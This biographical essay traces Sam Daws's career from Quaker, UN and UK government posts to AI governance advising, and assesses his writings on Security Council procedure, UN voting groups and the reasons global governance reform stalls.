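# Sam Daws: from United Nations official to AI governance adviser

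## Posts at the United Nations and in the British government

Sam Daws is a British specialist on the United Nations (UN). From about 1989 he worked for a Quaker office in Geneva, for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan in New York, for a British charity that campaigns on UN issues, and for two British government departments. He is now Senior Advisor to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research programme on the laws, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). He came to AI governance late, after some three decades spent on how states bargain with one another and why the bodies they set up are so hard to change.

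Most of the evidence about Daws's earlier posts comes from his own recollections and from profiles published by his employers and hosts. Such sources are generally reliable on job titles and duties but much less so on influence, because they are unlikely to dwell on advice that was not followed. A few remarks by former colleagues provide some further evidence about his influence.

### How the UN works

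The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, came into force on 24 October 1945. The organisation began with 51 member states and now has 193, an increase due mostly to decolonisation. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can debate almost any international question, but most of its resolutions are recommendations.

The fifteen-member Security Council has far more power because it can impose binding sanctions or authorise force. Five members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and hold a veto. Some decisions need both bodies. To join the UN, for example, a state has to avoid a veto in the Council and then win two-thirds of the vote in the Assembly. According to *New World* (2010), the magazine of the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK), Kosovo had the support of some 70 states in 2010, but not of Russia.

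The Secretary-General heads the UN's permanent staff and is its chief diplomat. The Secretary-General commands no troops and has little formal power over states, so works largely through mediation and public argument. Comfort Ero (2023), who leads the International Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, gave a recent example of how the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General complement each other. When the Council could not condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly did, and Secretary-General António Guterres worked on the deal that let grain leave through the Black Sea. The Secretary-General's immediate staff make up the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, on the 38th floor of UN headquarters in New York.

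### Early posts and an unfinished doctorate

Daws traces his interest in international affairs to a gap year in India, where he worked at a hospice in Calcutta and on a renewable energy project in Ladakh. He then took a degree in social anthropology with African and Asian development studies. In *Uniting the Nations*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he described his move into diplomacy as natural, because anthropology had made him curious about how people interact, which led him to wonder how countries cooperate.

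His first post connected with the UN was at the Quaker UN Office in Geneva, which represents Quakers at the UN and favours quiet diplomacy in small groups over public campaigning. The fullest biography, *Sam Daws*, a profile by Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, places him there "at the time of the fall of the Berlin Wall", around November 1989. The publications it lists support this and suggest what he worked on. They include a co-written report on the 1990 session of the UN Commission on Human Rights, published by the Quaker office, and articles from the same year on the environment and on the UN's conference for the least developed countries.

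He also took a master's degree in international conflict analysis. His MA thesis, at the University of Kent in 1991, was about what the world trade talks of the time meant for developing countries on patents and other intellectual property. He also worked as a parliamentary researcher for the incoming chair of the House of Commons Defence Committee, which scrutinises defence policy. Oxford DPIR gives neither the MP's name nor a date, but the MP was probably Bruce George, with whom Daws co-wrote a report on European security organisations in 1992.

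Daws then joined the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK) for the first time, as the first head of its UN and Conflict programme. UNA-UK is an independent membership charity that grew out of the League of Nations Union and has informed people about the UN and campaigned on its behalf since 1945. Accepting an award from the association, Ero recalled that she had met Daws on a train to an academic conference about thirty years earlier and told him she was interested in relations between states. He invited her to work on those ideas at UNA-UK. She began by cutting out press reports on peacekeeping once a week and stayed for nearly four years as an intern. Ero called Daws her "former boss" and thanked him for "opening the door" to her career. Her warmth suited the occasion, a UNA-UK reception that Daws attended, but her account confirms that he held the job and dates it to about 1993.

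Daws then began a doctorate in international relations at New College, Oxford, on Security Council reform. He left it unfinished to take the job in New York.

### In Kofi Annan's office, 2000–2003

Annan, a Ghanaian who joined the UN in 1962 as a budget officer, was the seventh Secretary-General and the first to rise through the organisation's ranks, according to UNA-UK's *UN briefings*. Daws served in his Executive Office from 2000 to 2003 as a First Officer, a middle rank among UN professional staff, above Second Officer and below Senior Officer. The phrase "First Officer to Kofi Annan" in Daws's biographies may make the post sound more senior to outsiders than it was.

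Daws worked directly for Kofi Annan as a note-taker for "a couple of years", in New York and on trips abroad, as he recalled in *Personal reflections on the passing of Kofi Annan* after Annan's death in 2018. The trips took him to China, Japan, Switzerland and Sweden, according to the *Cherwell* interview. A note-taker sits in on a leader's meetings and writes the record that colleagues later rely on, so Daws would have heard a good deal of diplomacy at first hand.

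Daws spent the other half of his job working for Annan's two successive communications directors, Shashi Tharoor and Edward Mortimer. Mortimer had been a leader-writer at *The Times* and chief foreign affairs commentator at the *Financial Times* before Annan hired him in 1998 as chief speechwriter. Daws and Tharoor published an article on humanitarian intervention in *World Policy Journal* in 2001, which is some evidence that Daws did more in the office than take minutes.

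The Millennium Summit of 2000 led to the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), eight targets on poverty, health and education for 2015. In 2001 Annan won a second term, and he and the UN shared the Nobel Peace Prize. On his way to work on 11 September that year, Daws saw the first tower of the World Trade Center in flames. The dispute over Iraq followed, then the war. In August 2003 a bomb at the UN compound in Iraq killed a close friend of Daws and several of his former colleagues. He told Cherwell that the attack had angered him, and that he had felt a need to turn that anger into a renewed commitment to making the UN work.

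That answer resembles what Daws says he learned from Annan. Daws never saw him lose his temper. When annoyed, Annan went quiet, and Daws sensed that he thought anger achieved nothing and preferred to focus on what to do next. Daws also recalls more political lessons. Annan accepted the UN's share of blame for failing to stop the massacres in Rwanda and Srebrenica, but he insisted on correcting the weak mandates and inadequate resources that states had given the missions together with the UN staff's poor execution of them. He held to the principles of the Charter while working out what governments could be persuaded to accept. He also sought partners among companies, charities and foundations, because he thought even the largest states could not solve some problems alone.

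Annan called these "problems without passports". Daws used the phrase in the *Cherwell* interview, giving avian flu and migration caused by climate change as examples. The idea is an argument for having a UN, because harms that cross borders freely require an international response.

Daws wrote the recollection as a tribute soon after Annan's death, for a charity that counted Annan as a friend. It contains no criticism of Annan and no example of advice that Daws gave. It is strongest as evidence of what Daws saw and admired, and does not show how far he shaped anything that Annan did.

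### Running UNA-UK, 2004–2010

Daws returned to UNA-UK in 2004, this time as Executive Director. The organisation was small and short of money. The staff directory in UNA-UK's *New World* (2006) lists volunteers looking after the website and some of the finance work. In the same issue, Daws told members that merging two editions of the magazine had helped keep costs down.

His column in that issue gives a fair picture of the job. Throughout 2005 UNA-UK ran a public consultation for the Foreign Office on Annan's proposals for UN reform, with ten large regional events and some smaller ones. It passed participants' views to the Foreign Office before the UN World Summit that September, so that officials could consider them when preparing for the negotiations. There is no record of whether the views changed the British position. Daws told members that anyone hoping for a moment like the founding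 conference in San Francisco would be disappointed by the summit's outcome, though he thought it had produced several concrete achievements.

One of these was the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states share a duty to shield people from genocide and similar crimes when their own government will not. Daws considered it one of the most significant developments in humanitarian law since 1945, but said its value depended on whether states acted on it. UNA-UK immediately pressed for such action, urging the Foreign Secretary to table a Security Council resolution on atrocities in Uganda. The charity was also campaigning on trade, calling for a national debate about replacing Britain's Trident nuclear weapons, and trying to recruit members in their late twenties and thirties, whom it had trouble keeping. On 31 January 2006 it hosted Annan, who spoke at Central Hall Westminster on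 the sixtieth anniversary of the first meetings of the General Assembly and the Security Council.

The clearest statement by anyone other than Daws about the effect of his work comes from Lord Hannay, a former British ambassador to the UN who chaired the association from January 2006 to January 2011. In his farewell message, printed by UNA-UK (2011), Hannay wrote that the association had overcome "severe financial difficulties" and become a respected voice. He thanked those who had made the revival possible, "former Executive Director Sam Daws in particular". Hannay was hardly neutral, since he had presided over the period he was praising, but he had worked with Daws for more than four years and did not have to name him.

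The undated *Cherwell* interview is probably from 2008 or 2009, since it refers to Ban Ki-moon as Secretary-General and to the global credit crunch. Daws feared that governments would use the financial crisis as an excuse to break their promises on poverty and the environment. He answered the complaint that the UN is a bloated bureaucracy by saying that it employed fewer people than Disneyland and Disney World. He defended the Security Council on grounds of realism, calling it a "marriage of power and representation". The newspaper credited him with twenty years "serving the UN", although only one of his posts up to then, the one in Annan's office, was on the UN's own staff.

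By autumn 2010 Phil Mulligan had succeeded Daws at UNA-UK. Daws became UK Representative of the United Nations Foundation, an American charity that the media owner Ted Turner founded to support UN causes. His biographies do not describe the work, though one adds "Senior Advisor" to the title.

### The Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the new development goals

He then joined the civil service. The author's note to a book he co-wrote on Security Council procedure, which the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, shows the order of his posts. He was first a Senior Principal Research Analyst in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's Multilateral Policy Directorate, which dealt with the UN and similar bodies. He then moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other departments, as Deputy Director for the UN in the "Prime Minister's Post-2015 team".

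That team's name refers to the year the MDGs would expire. In May 2012 Ban Ki-moon invited the Prime Minister, David Cameron, to co-chair a high-level panel on what should follow them, with Presidents Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono of Indonesia and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. A high-level panel is a temporary group of senior figures who make recommendations on an international problem. This one had 27 members and less than a year to report. The International Development Committee's *Post-2015 Development Goals*, a House of Commons report of January 2013, gives the timetable: an introductory meeting in New York in September 2012, a working session in London that autumn, then meetings in Liberia, Indonesia and New York again, with the panel's report due at the end of May 2013.

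The MPs on the committee had doubts about the arrangements. The panel's secretariat, under the economist Homi Kharas, was not fully running until December 2012 and had a core of seven or eight people. The Commission for Africa, a comparable body whose findings fed into the 2005 G8 summit, had employed 42. The committee also regretted that the panel published no notes of its private meetings. Without such notes, it is hard to trace an idea in the final report to the person who proposed it.

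The panel's report, *A New Global Partnership* (United Nations, 2013), called for an end to extreme poverty by 2030. *What happens now*, a New York University briefing by Alex Evans and David Steven, picked out two further aims: joining development policy more closely to environmental sustainability, and building a global partnership to carry out the programme. The panel had also consulted far more widely than the makers of the MDGs. More than 5,000 groups in 120 countries took part, according to the British government's announcement, *We can end global poverty by 2030*.

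The panel's report contributed early ideas for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted in September 2015, but did not create them. States had already agreed on the idea of such goals at the Rio+20 conference in 2012, and a separate working group of governments was preparing proposals. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, noted at the time that UN officials expected the two efforts to converge. Governments then had to negotiate the final text among themselves. Oxford DPIR's description of the panel as the "UN Panel on the creation of the Sustainable Development Goals" therefore combines several separate steps.

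Two Oxford profiles describe Daws's role differently. In the Oxford DPIR profile, he was Deputy Director "supporting the Prime Minister's role as Co-Chair". In Oxford Martin School's *Sam Daws*, he "advised the British Prime Minister on the SDGs", which suggests that he personally advised Cameron on the goals. The first description would fit an official who prepared papers and positions within a team, and it is better supported. It agrees with the job title in the book's author note, and University of Oxford's *The UN at a time of geopolitical divisions* (2023), the notice for a talk he gave, has almost the same wording. It also matches the MPs' 2013 finding that a committee of officials from across Whitehall was supporting Cameron as co-chair. Daws was one of several people on the British side, where David Hallam, of the Department for International Development, led the UK team on the framework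 to follow the MDGs. Daws may also have advised Cameron directly, but no published example has come to light.

No government document has been found that names Daws in his Foreign Office or Cabinet Office post. The committee's account of the panel process does not mention him, and his biographies give no dates for either post. He left UNA-UK in 2010 and went to the UN Foundation before entering government, and the panel began work in the second half of 2012. The author's note to the book, which reached reviewers in 2014, describes both government posts as recent and lists him as already directing a project on UN governance and reform at Oxford. On that evidence, he had left the Cabinet Office at least several months before the member states adopted the SDGs.

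## Books and articles on how the United Nations works

Daws published on the UN while he held most of these posts. His books and articles are firmer evidence of what he knows than his job titles, because anyone can check them. Most deal with which states sit on which UN bodies, how those states vote, and how far UN practice has moved from the text of the Charter.

### The Oxford Handbook

Daws edited *The Oxford Handbook on the United Nations*, a one-volume survey, with Thomas G. Weiss, a political scientist at the City University of New York. Weiss led the UN Intellectual History Project, a study of the UN's role in developing ideas. Oxford University Press published the handbook in 2007 and a second edition in 2018. The first edition had almost fifty contributors, some of them former UN officials. After an introduction, the handbook covers theories of the UN, its principal organs, its dealings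 with outside actors, peace and security, human rights and development, and prospects for reform.

According to a review of the first edition on H-Soz-Kult, a German online forum for historians, Weiss and Daws began with the political scientist Inis Claude's idea that there are two United Nations, one made up of the member states that take decisions and the other of the international civil servants. The editors added a third, made up of the independent experts and consultants who supply research and ideas. Daws has worked in all three at different times.

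In their introduction to the second edition, *The United Nations*, the editors asked for more precision about what had and had not changed since 1945. They grouped the main changes under four headings: new threats and technological opportunities, the growing role of non-state actors, new understandings of state sovereignty, and a world with several centres of power. They also warned that it is difficult to define change, to decide what counts as success or failure, and to track the ups and downs of world politics. The last warning is sound, since the end of the Cold War freed the Security Council from deadlock, but divided votes have become much more common again since about 2010. However, "continuity and change" is more a way of sorting evidence than a thesis, and it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it.

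The H-Soz-Kult reviewer, writing as a historian, found the Handbook highly valuable but thin on history. None of the contributors was a historian, and less than two of the 17 pages in the chapter on the Security Council covered its history. The references were overwhelmingly to work in English, most of it American. The reviewer also thought the contributors were too sympathetic to the UN, because they all tended to be reformers and none asked whether the existing system was simply unfit for global problems.

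The reviewer partly answers the complaint about history by accepting that history was not the book's main purpose and praising a chapter on natural resources that devotes ten of its 16 pages to it. The second edition gives history more attention, with a chapter by Justin Morris on the UN's origins directly after the introduction. The complaint that the book is too sympathetic to the UN is harder to answer. Some contributors sharply criticised particular arrangements, as when Ralph Wilde traced the UN's trusteeship system for colonial territories to a racist idea of civilisation, but this is different from doubting the institution itself. Daws's own writing has the same limit, since he nearly always asks how to improve the UN and seldom whether states would do better with something else.

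The second edition also widened a chapter on knowledge to cover norms. The publisher's description of *The Oxford Handbook on the United Nations* lists technological innovation among the rapid changes the book considers.

### The Procedure of the UN Security Council

*The Procedure of the UN Security Council* is narrower and more technical. It first appeared in 1975, and Sydney Bailey was still its sole author in 1988. Daws joined him for the third edition (1998), which ran to almost 700 pages. The two had already written a short political guide to the UN. The fourth edition, by Loraine Sievers and Daws (2014), brought the account up to the start of that year. It had over 450 pages of new material, according to the University of Oxford's *New Publications by CIS Research Associate Sam Daws*. It is not clear how much of that Daws wrote. Sievers, who had worked for the UN for more than thirty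 years, is the first-named author and maintains the website that keeps the book up to date.

Diplomats need a book like this because the Council never finished writing its rules, and many answers about procedure have to be found in its past practice. In 1946 a committee of experts tried but failed to agree on which matters the veto covered and what should happen if a permanent member abstained. The Soviet Union wanted the rules to spell out where the veto applied, while Western states preferred to decide case by case, as the website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council explains. The Council postponed the question, and the rules have been "provisional" ever since.

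Abstention is a good example. Article 27(3) of the Charter says that a substantive decision needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means that all five must vote in favour, so that an abstention would work as a veto. The future permanent members gave that impression at the San Francisco conference in 1945, although they were still debating the point in private. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, traced how practice went the other way:

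- On 29 April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain, noting that a vote against would make its adoption impossible. The Council declared the resolution adopted.
- In 1947 Britain abstained on Indonesia and said it did not want this to count as a veto. The Council's president, a Syrian, replied that the point was already settled, and no member challenged him.
- In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, endorsed the practice in an opinion on Namibia. A permanent member that wants to block a resolution has to vote against it.

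The question came up again on 10 January 2020, when the Council voted on aid crossings into Syria. Britain, China, Russia and the United States abstained, which left France as the only permanent member in favour. Some observers wondered whether the resolution would have failed if France had abstained too. Sievers and Daws said it would still have passed. There was a precedent from December 1973, when ten elected members carried a resolution on a Middle East conference without any votes from the permanent five. This was impossible before the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, because a resolution needed seven votes and there were only six elected members.

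Procedural motions also need nine votes in favour, but the veto does not apply, so a permanent member can be outvoted. On 31 January 2022 the Council met at the request of the United States to discuss the Russian troops gathering on Ukraine's border. Russia asked for a vote on the agenda and lost by ten votes to two, with three abstentions. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, counted more than thirty such votes in that period. Most were about adopting the agenda, because members can stop a meeting by blocking its agenda. In March 2024 Russia wanted a meeting on the anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Nobody voted against it, but twelve members abstained, so the meeting did not go ahead.

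A rule can also go unused in practice. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully. On 15 March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the next day's referendum in Crimea invalid. Sievers and Daws (2017) report in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that no Council member argued at the meeting that Russia was obliged to abstain. Australia and Ukraine drew attention to the rule at a debate that October. Sievers and Daws set out the statements without giving a verdict. That restraint suits a reference work for diplomats on all sides, but it leaves open whether years of neglect have weakened the duty to abstain.

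Sievers and Daws were less reserved about enlarging the Council. They noted that the presidency rotates monthly in alphabetical order and elected members serve for two years, so on a Council of more than 24 some would leave without ever presiding. UN Tribune's *Book Review* (2014) highlighted this point. It also reported that they favoured more contact between the Council and other states, but feared that constant argument about its unrepresentative membership might give states an excuse to defy its decisions.

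### Where the UN's voting groups came from

Daws's unfinished doctorate was on Council reform, and he also wrote a chapter on a neglected part of that subject, the origins of the UN's regional groups. The UN shares out seats on its smaller bodies among five groups of states: Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and "Western Europe and Others". Little had been published on how these groups came about, so Daws used diplomatic archives in Canberra, London and Washington. The chapter appears in Thakur's *What is Equitable Geographic Representation in the Twenty-first Century* (1999), the report of a seminar in New York for about forty ambassadors and their deputies.

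Daws argued that the groups, despite their geographical names, grew out of political bargains that became precedent. In April 1945 the United States proposed a committee to run the San Francisco conference. After negotiation with the Soviet Union, the committee consisted of the five future permanent members and nine other states. In the first elections, eight of those nine won seats on the Security Council or the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), including all six elected seats on the Security Council. The great powers also reached "gentlemen's agreements" on how many seats each region should have, but did not settle which states belonged to which region. Britain proposed a seat for the "Near and Far East", which could have excluded Ethiopia and Liberia, while the American version, "Near East and Africa", could have excluded the Philippines.

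China warned at the first elections that the pattern should not become permanent. It lasted until decolonisation changed the UN's membership. African and Asian states made up 24 per cent of members in 1945 and 55 per cent in 1967. They competed for seats meant for other regions and pressed for larger councils. In 1957 they joined the Latin American and Soviet groups to pass a resolution that created the category "Western Europe and other countries" over the objections of the states in it. France protested that no such group existed. By 1964 the group's members were deciding who could join, and they allowed Australia, Canada and New Zealand but not Israel or South Africa.

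Daws concluded from this history that the changes of 1945 to 1963 needed a large shift in membership, states that felt excluded, and the means to act on their discontent. Reform came either by outvoting the minority or by negotiation, which worked only because the regions that lost ground gained something else or feared a worse outcome. He therefore suggested that anyone proposing new groups should ask, among other things, what each side would gain, what the body in question decides, and how the plan deals with powerful states.

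This account mostly describes the private motives of Western diplomats, because he used their archives. His main conclusion does not depend on these motives, since the elections and resolutions are on public record. The five groups have also lasted. Estonia, Israel and Palau were outside them in 1999, but every member state now belongs to one, according to a paper by Sievers for 1 for 8 Billion, a campaign on how the UN chooses its Secretary-General.

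### A council for economic and social affairs

Daws's most ambitious proposal was for a new UN body. He and Frances Stewart, an Oxford development economist, proposed it in a 1995 report for the charity Christian Aid. A later version, *An Economic and Social Security Council at the United Nations* (Stewart and Daws, 1998), developed an idea from the economist Hans Singer. The fullest statement of the proposal is a working paper (Stewart and Daws, 2001).

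They argued that the world needed economic government for much the same reasons that a country does. States ignore the harm that their policies do abroad, they cannot control flows of money and labour alone, and some lack the means or the will to meet goals on poverty that they have all accepted. Existing bodies could not fill the gap because of how they voted. Developing countries had a majority in ECOSOC, so rich countries refused to give it power. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank votes depended on money, so rich countries could always prevail. Stewart and Daws compared the balance in each body, counting Eastern Europe as developed:

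| Body | Developed countries' share | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 71% of votes | Votes weighted by financial contribution |
| IMF | 69% of votes | Votes weighted by financial contribution |
| ECOSOC | 35% of members | Simple majority |
| Security Council | 53% of members | Nine votes and no veto |
| Proposed council | 52% of members | Two-thirds majority, with no veto |

The new council would replace ECOSOC. Ten seats would go to the largest economies, reviewed every twelve years, and the General Assembly would elect the other members. In the paper's sample distribution, developed countries have eleven seats and developing countries ten. If all members were present, a decision would need 14 votes, so each group would need some support from the other. The council could give binding directions to the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, but would mostly make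 recommendations to governments.

The paper's explanation of ECOSOC's weakness is also an argument against its proposal. Rich countries controlled the boards of the institutions concerned, and would have had to let a body they could not control overrule them. The United States alone held almost 18.5 per cent of IMF votes, enough to block the most important decisions. Stewart and Daws cited a series of similar proposals since 1985 as a sign of wide support, but governments had adopted none of them, which suggests resistance at least as strongly. The pair did not claim to have found the right balance, and they invited other formulas. States have not created the council, and ECOSOC remains in place.

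### The count of fourteen books

Oxford DPIR says Daws has "written or co-edited 14 books on the UN". Its list counts separately the eight volumes of *The United Nations*, a set of articles by many scholars that he and Natalie Samarasinghe edited for the publisher Sage in 2015. The other six are the Handbook, the *Procedure*, the short guide with Bailey, a collection of documents on UN reform, and two volumes with Paul Taylor. An author's note from about 2014 gave his total as six, so the Sage set accounts for the increase.

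The figure of fourteen is accurate, but Daws had a co-author or co-editor on every one, and most are collections or reference works rather than separate studies. Editing them took wide reading and good judgement about other people's research, while the chapter on electoral groups is better evidence of his own research. The publications show that he knows the UN's rules, precedents and voting groups well. They do not show expertise in AI. The articles and reports on the same list date from 1989 to 2021, and none of their titles mentions AI.

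## Arguments about why reform of international institutions stalls

Daws and Stewart's 1990s proposal for an economic council gave the governments that would lose power little reason to agree to it. In Together First's *How to save the world: Ten lessons from the history of global governance reform* (2019), Daws asked more generally why so many proposals to improve global governance fail. Global governance here means the ways in which states, international bodies, firms and others manage common problems without a world government.

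Together First was a campaign by more than 150 non-governmental organisations (NGOs). UNA-UK, Daws's former employer, launched it with the Stimson Center and two other groups, and ran its secretariat. The Global Challenges Foundation, which looks for better ways to manage major threats to humanity, paid for Daws's work. The campaign planned to consult the public and experts, then give world leaders a "to-do list" before the UN's 75th anniversary summit in September 2020. The report was meant to help the campaign avoid repeating old mistakes.

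Daws reviewed treaties, UN strategies and the recommendations of earlier commissions. He did not define success or count how many proposals of each kind governments had adopted, so his ten observations are the judgement of an experienced practitioner. UNA-UK had already made the central observation when it launched the campaign, before the report appeared. It said that most past attempts at reform had stalled "not for a lack of ideas" but because of political realities. Daws may have held this view for years, but the campaign and the report are not independent sources for it.

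A policy paper like this is good evidence of what Daws advised and when, but not that anyone took the advice. UNA-UK later wrote that the UN's anniversary consultation and Guterres's subsequent report, *Our Common Agenda*, reflected Together First's priorities. However, UNA-UK was assessing its own campaign and did not mention Daws's report.

### From agreed plans to political will

The Together First report covers five risks: climate change, the collapse of ecosystems, pandemics and drug-resistant infections, weapons of mass destruction, and new technology. Daws wrote that governments had already agreed on what to do about most of them. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) came with 169 targets, the World Health Organization (WHO) had a five-year plan, and a 2015 framework covered disasters. Outsiders can miss such plans because diplomats seldom label them "global governance" or "catastrophic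 risk". Daws attributed the lack of progress to conflicts over interests, priorities and money, obstacles within institutions, and sometimes psychological denial.

His best example is states' reluctance to pay for the UN's early-warning and lessons-learned units. These units produce nothing as visible as vaccinated children, and a body that can do its own analysis may use it to criticise the states that fund it. Guterres said he wanted prevention to be his legacy and appointed several senior advisers on it, but two years on, Daws saw "little concrete to show for it".

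Daws argues that redesigning the whole system would not remove these obstacles, because no single system exists. Apart from Security Council sanctions and World Trade Organization rulings on trade disputes, most cooperation is voluntary and runs through overlapping networks of states, regional bodies, cities and firms. There is no central authority to carry out a new design, so he expects "big bang" proposals to "stay on the shelf" if they lack a path to adoption.

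Daws also thought that trying to replace existing bodies could do harm. In his view, nationalism had risen and cooperation had declined since 2015. New institutions set up by a few willing states would have less support than the old ones, and the attempt to create them would weaken the old ones in the meantime. He thought the likely result was "something worse". He also saw existing forums as insurance, since states would need somewhere credible to meet when an unforeseen risk appeared.

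For changes due by about 2030, he therefore preferred proposals that built on agreed plans and made clear who would act, where the money would come from and how supporters would get past the obstacles. Studies of high-level panels suggested to him that steering a report through the politics after publication takes at least as long as producing it. The last of the ten observations is that political will can change, and that coalitions of campaigners, businesses, sympathetic foreign ministries and UN officials can shift it at key moments.

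The evidence is weakest on this last point, because Daws cited only coalitions that he considered successful, including the campaigns for the International Criminal Court and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Without failures for comparison, these examples cannot show how often the method works. He also credited Make Poverty History with helping to "incubate" the MDGs, but that campaign took place in 2005, five years after the Millennium Summit that led to the goals.

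### The Paris Agreement as an example

Climate change illustrates the argument. Governments broadly accepted the conclusion of the UN's panel of climate scientists that human activity was making the problem worse, but they could not agree on who should cut emissions. According to Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, UN negotiators spent more than twenty years on a misguided attempt to set mandatory reductions. The agreement of December 2015 instead lets each state choose its own target, which other states can then compare and review. It created no world authority and avoided the conflict of interests by leaving the hardest decision to national governments.

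The major NGOs also formed a coalition, coordinating their lobbying before the summit through a portal supported by the European Climate Foundation, in consultation with the UN's climate secretariat. Daws wrote in the Together First report that this had reportedly made a notable difference to states' ambition and to last-minute compromises, but he did not say who had made that judgement.

He concluded that a new framework would be counterproductive because the problem was a lack of ambition. He acknowledged that the pledges fell well short of what was needed to limit warming to 1.5 or at most 2 degrees, and that success also depended on ways of removing greenhouse gases from the air that nobody had yet developed. Paris is therefore good evidence for his account of how states come to adopt an agreement, but much weaker evidence that the agreements they are willing to adopt will be enough.

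### What he wrote about AI in 2019

The argument does not fit new technology well, because it starts from plans that already exist. Daws wrote in the same Together First report that new technology had no comprehensive framework. Many of the risks were new, and the problem kept changing as the technology did. Governments were also particularly sensitive about technologies with military uses.

Daws had most to say about cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. A UN group of experts had proposed that existing international law applied to cyberspace, but it is often very hard to prove who carried out a cyberattack. He thought the UN's work on norms was at an early stage, while China, Russia and NATO were pressing ahead with new cyber capabilities.

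Daws discussed AI mainly as something that could amplify other threats. Autonomous weapons, cyber weapons and gene editing might become more dangerous if algorithms ran them without human supervision. He also saw AI as useful to the UN, citing a platform that the UN's environment agency had built with Google and the European Commission to monitor the world's fresh water. He did not discuss whether advanced AI systems might be dangerous in themselves, although he recommended the work of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies that question among others. He gave his talk *AI and Peace and Security* five years later, in 2024.

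Daws suggested that NGOs help to design treaties or codes of conduct that could become "building blocks" for a wider mechanism on new technology. He pointed to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had modelled its lobbying on the landmines campaign. The landmines campaign is a more useful guide to lobbying than to what a treaty could achieve, because states can count and destroy landmines, whereas Daws had just described emerging technology as a moving target.

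The landmines treaty has also lost members since he wrote. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig til nödvändig* notes that all five border Russia and gave the worsening security situation as their reason. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Daws had presented changes in political will as grounds for hope, but such changes can also weaken a treaty.

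### Rebuilding trust, 2021

In 2019, Daws named health preparedness as one of two areas in which governments had shown that they could act on prevention. After COVID-19 broke out, he wrote in *Rebuilding trust is central to the UN's future*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, that the international community had "manifestly underinvested" in it (Daws, 2021). A monitoring board set up by the WHO and the World Bank had warned of such a pandemic in September 2019. Daws concluded that warnings achieve little unless governments have an incentive to act early. The pandemic supported his view that plans alone are not enough, but he had overestimated progress on health preparedness.

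When the article appeared, member states had given Guterres a year to report on how the UN should respond to the pandemic and other global problems. Daws argued that Guterres needed to rebuild trust between the great powers, between rich and poor countries, and between citizens and institutions.

Daws observed that China had invested both in the UN and in minilateral forums, which are smaller groups of states that cooperate outside universal bodies. His examples were the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the BRICS group and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Western governments both admired and distrusted this flexibility, and could not agree on how to respond. Britain wanted to expand the G7 into a larger meeting of democracies, but some Europeans feared that this would deepen divisions with China. Daws expected more informal groups to form across regions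 within the UN, and suggested that Guterres encourage smaller states to act as "bridge builders" where the groups overlapped.

Developing countries, by contrast, feared that if the Secretary-General did more to raise private money, rich countries would find it easier to forget their promises on aid, trade and debt. Daws proposed that developing countries lead such efforts themselves, as Jamaica was doing with Canada in a group on paying for the SDGs. He also suggested starting partnerships outside the UN and linking them to it once they had proved useful to both rich and poor countries. This was consistent with his emphasis on states two years earlier. Chatham House's *Reflections on building more inclusive global governance* (2021), a summary of expert roundtables to which the article referred readers, likewise called states "the anchor of the international system".

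In the article, Daws treated AI as a matter of rivalry between states, whereas he had earlier treated it mainly as an amplifier of other threats. He wanted Guterres to identify areas where China and the West could cooperate, such as health, food security and climate, and to foster new norms for managing "strategic competition" in AI, big data, cyber resilience, gene editing and automation. But AI was only one of the five fields he listed, and he did not say what the norms should contain or how anyone would enforce them.

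### The case for starting from a new design

COVID-19 could also support the opposite conclusion, that a system which had plans and a warning and still failed needs rebuilding. *Some Immediate Steps Forward* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) had made the general case for rebuilding just before the pandemic. Augusto Lopez-Claros, a former World Bank official, heads the Global Governance Forum, which campaigns for a new UN Charter. The paper argued that "tinkering at the edges" had left the basic problem, an outdated idea of national sovereignty, untouched since 1945, and that the growing risks left no time for gradual change. It answered the charge of utopianism by calling it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect governments to muddle through, because this assumes that the world is stable enough to survive it.

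Their book, *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, also directly challenges Daws's way of choosing proposals. Its summary of the opening chapter warns against ideas that seem "politically feasible" but do not solve urgent problems.

The alternative is a conference to rewrite the Charter. In *A Second United Nations Charter*, Lopez-Claros (2024) set out what the conference might agree, including a Security Council of 25 members, a parliamentary assembly and a 54-member council for the environment. Under Article 109 of the present Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call such a conference, so no state can veto it. A permanent member could still block the outcome by refusing to ratify it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues suggested that a majority of states could then found a successor organisation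 and leave the others to decide whether to join.

They pointed out that the landmines treaty and the International Criminal Court both went ahead without the initial consent of the great powers. Daws had used the same two cases to show what coalitions can do within the existing system. The cases support his argument better than theirs, because a group of states can give up a weapon without waiting for others, but an organisation that exists to keep the peace among great powers can do little without them.

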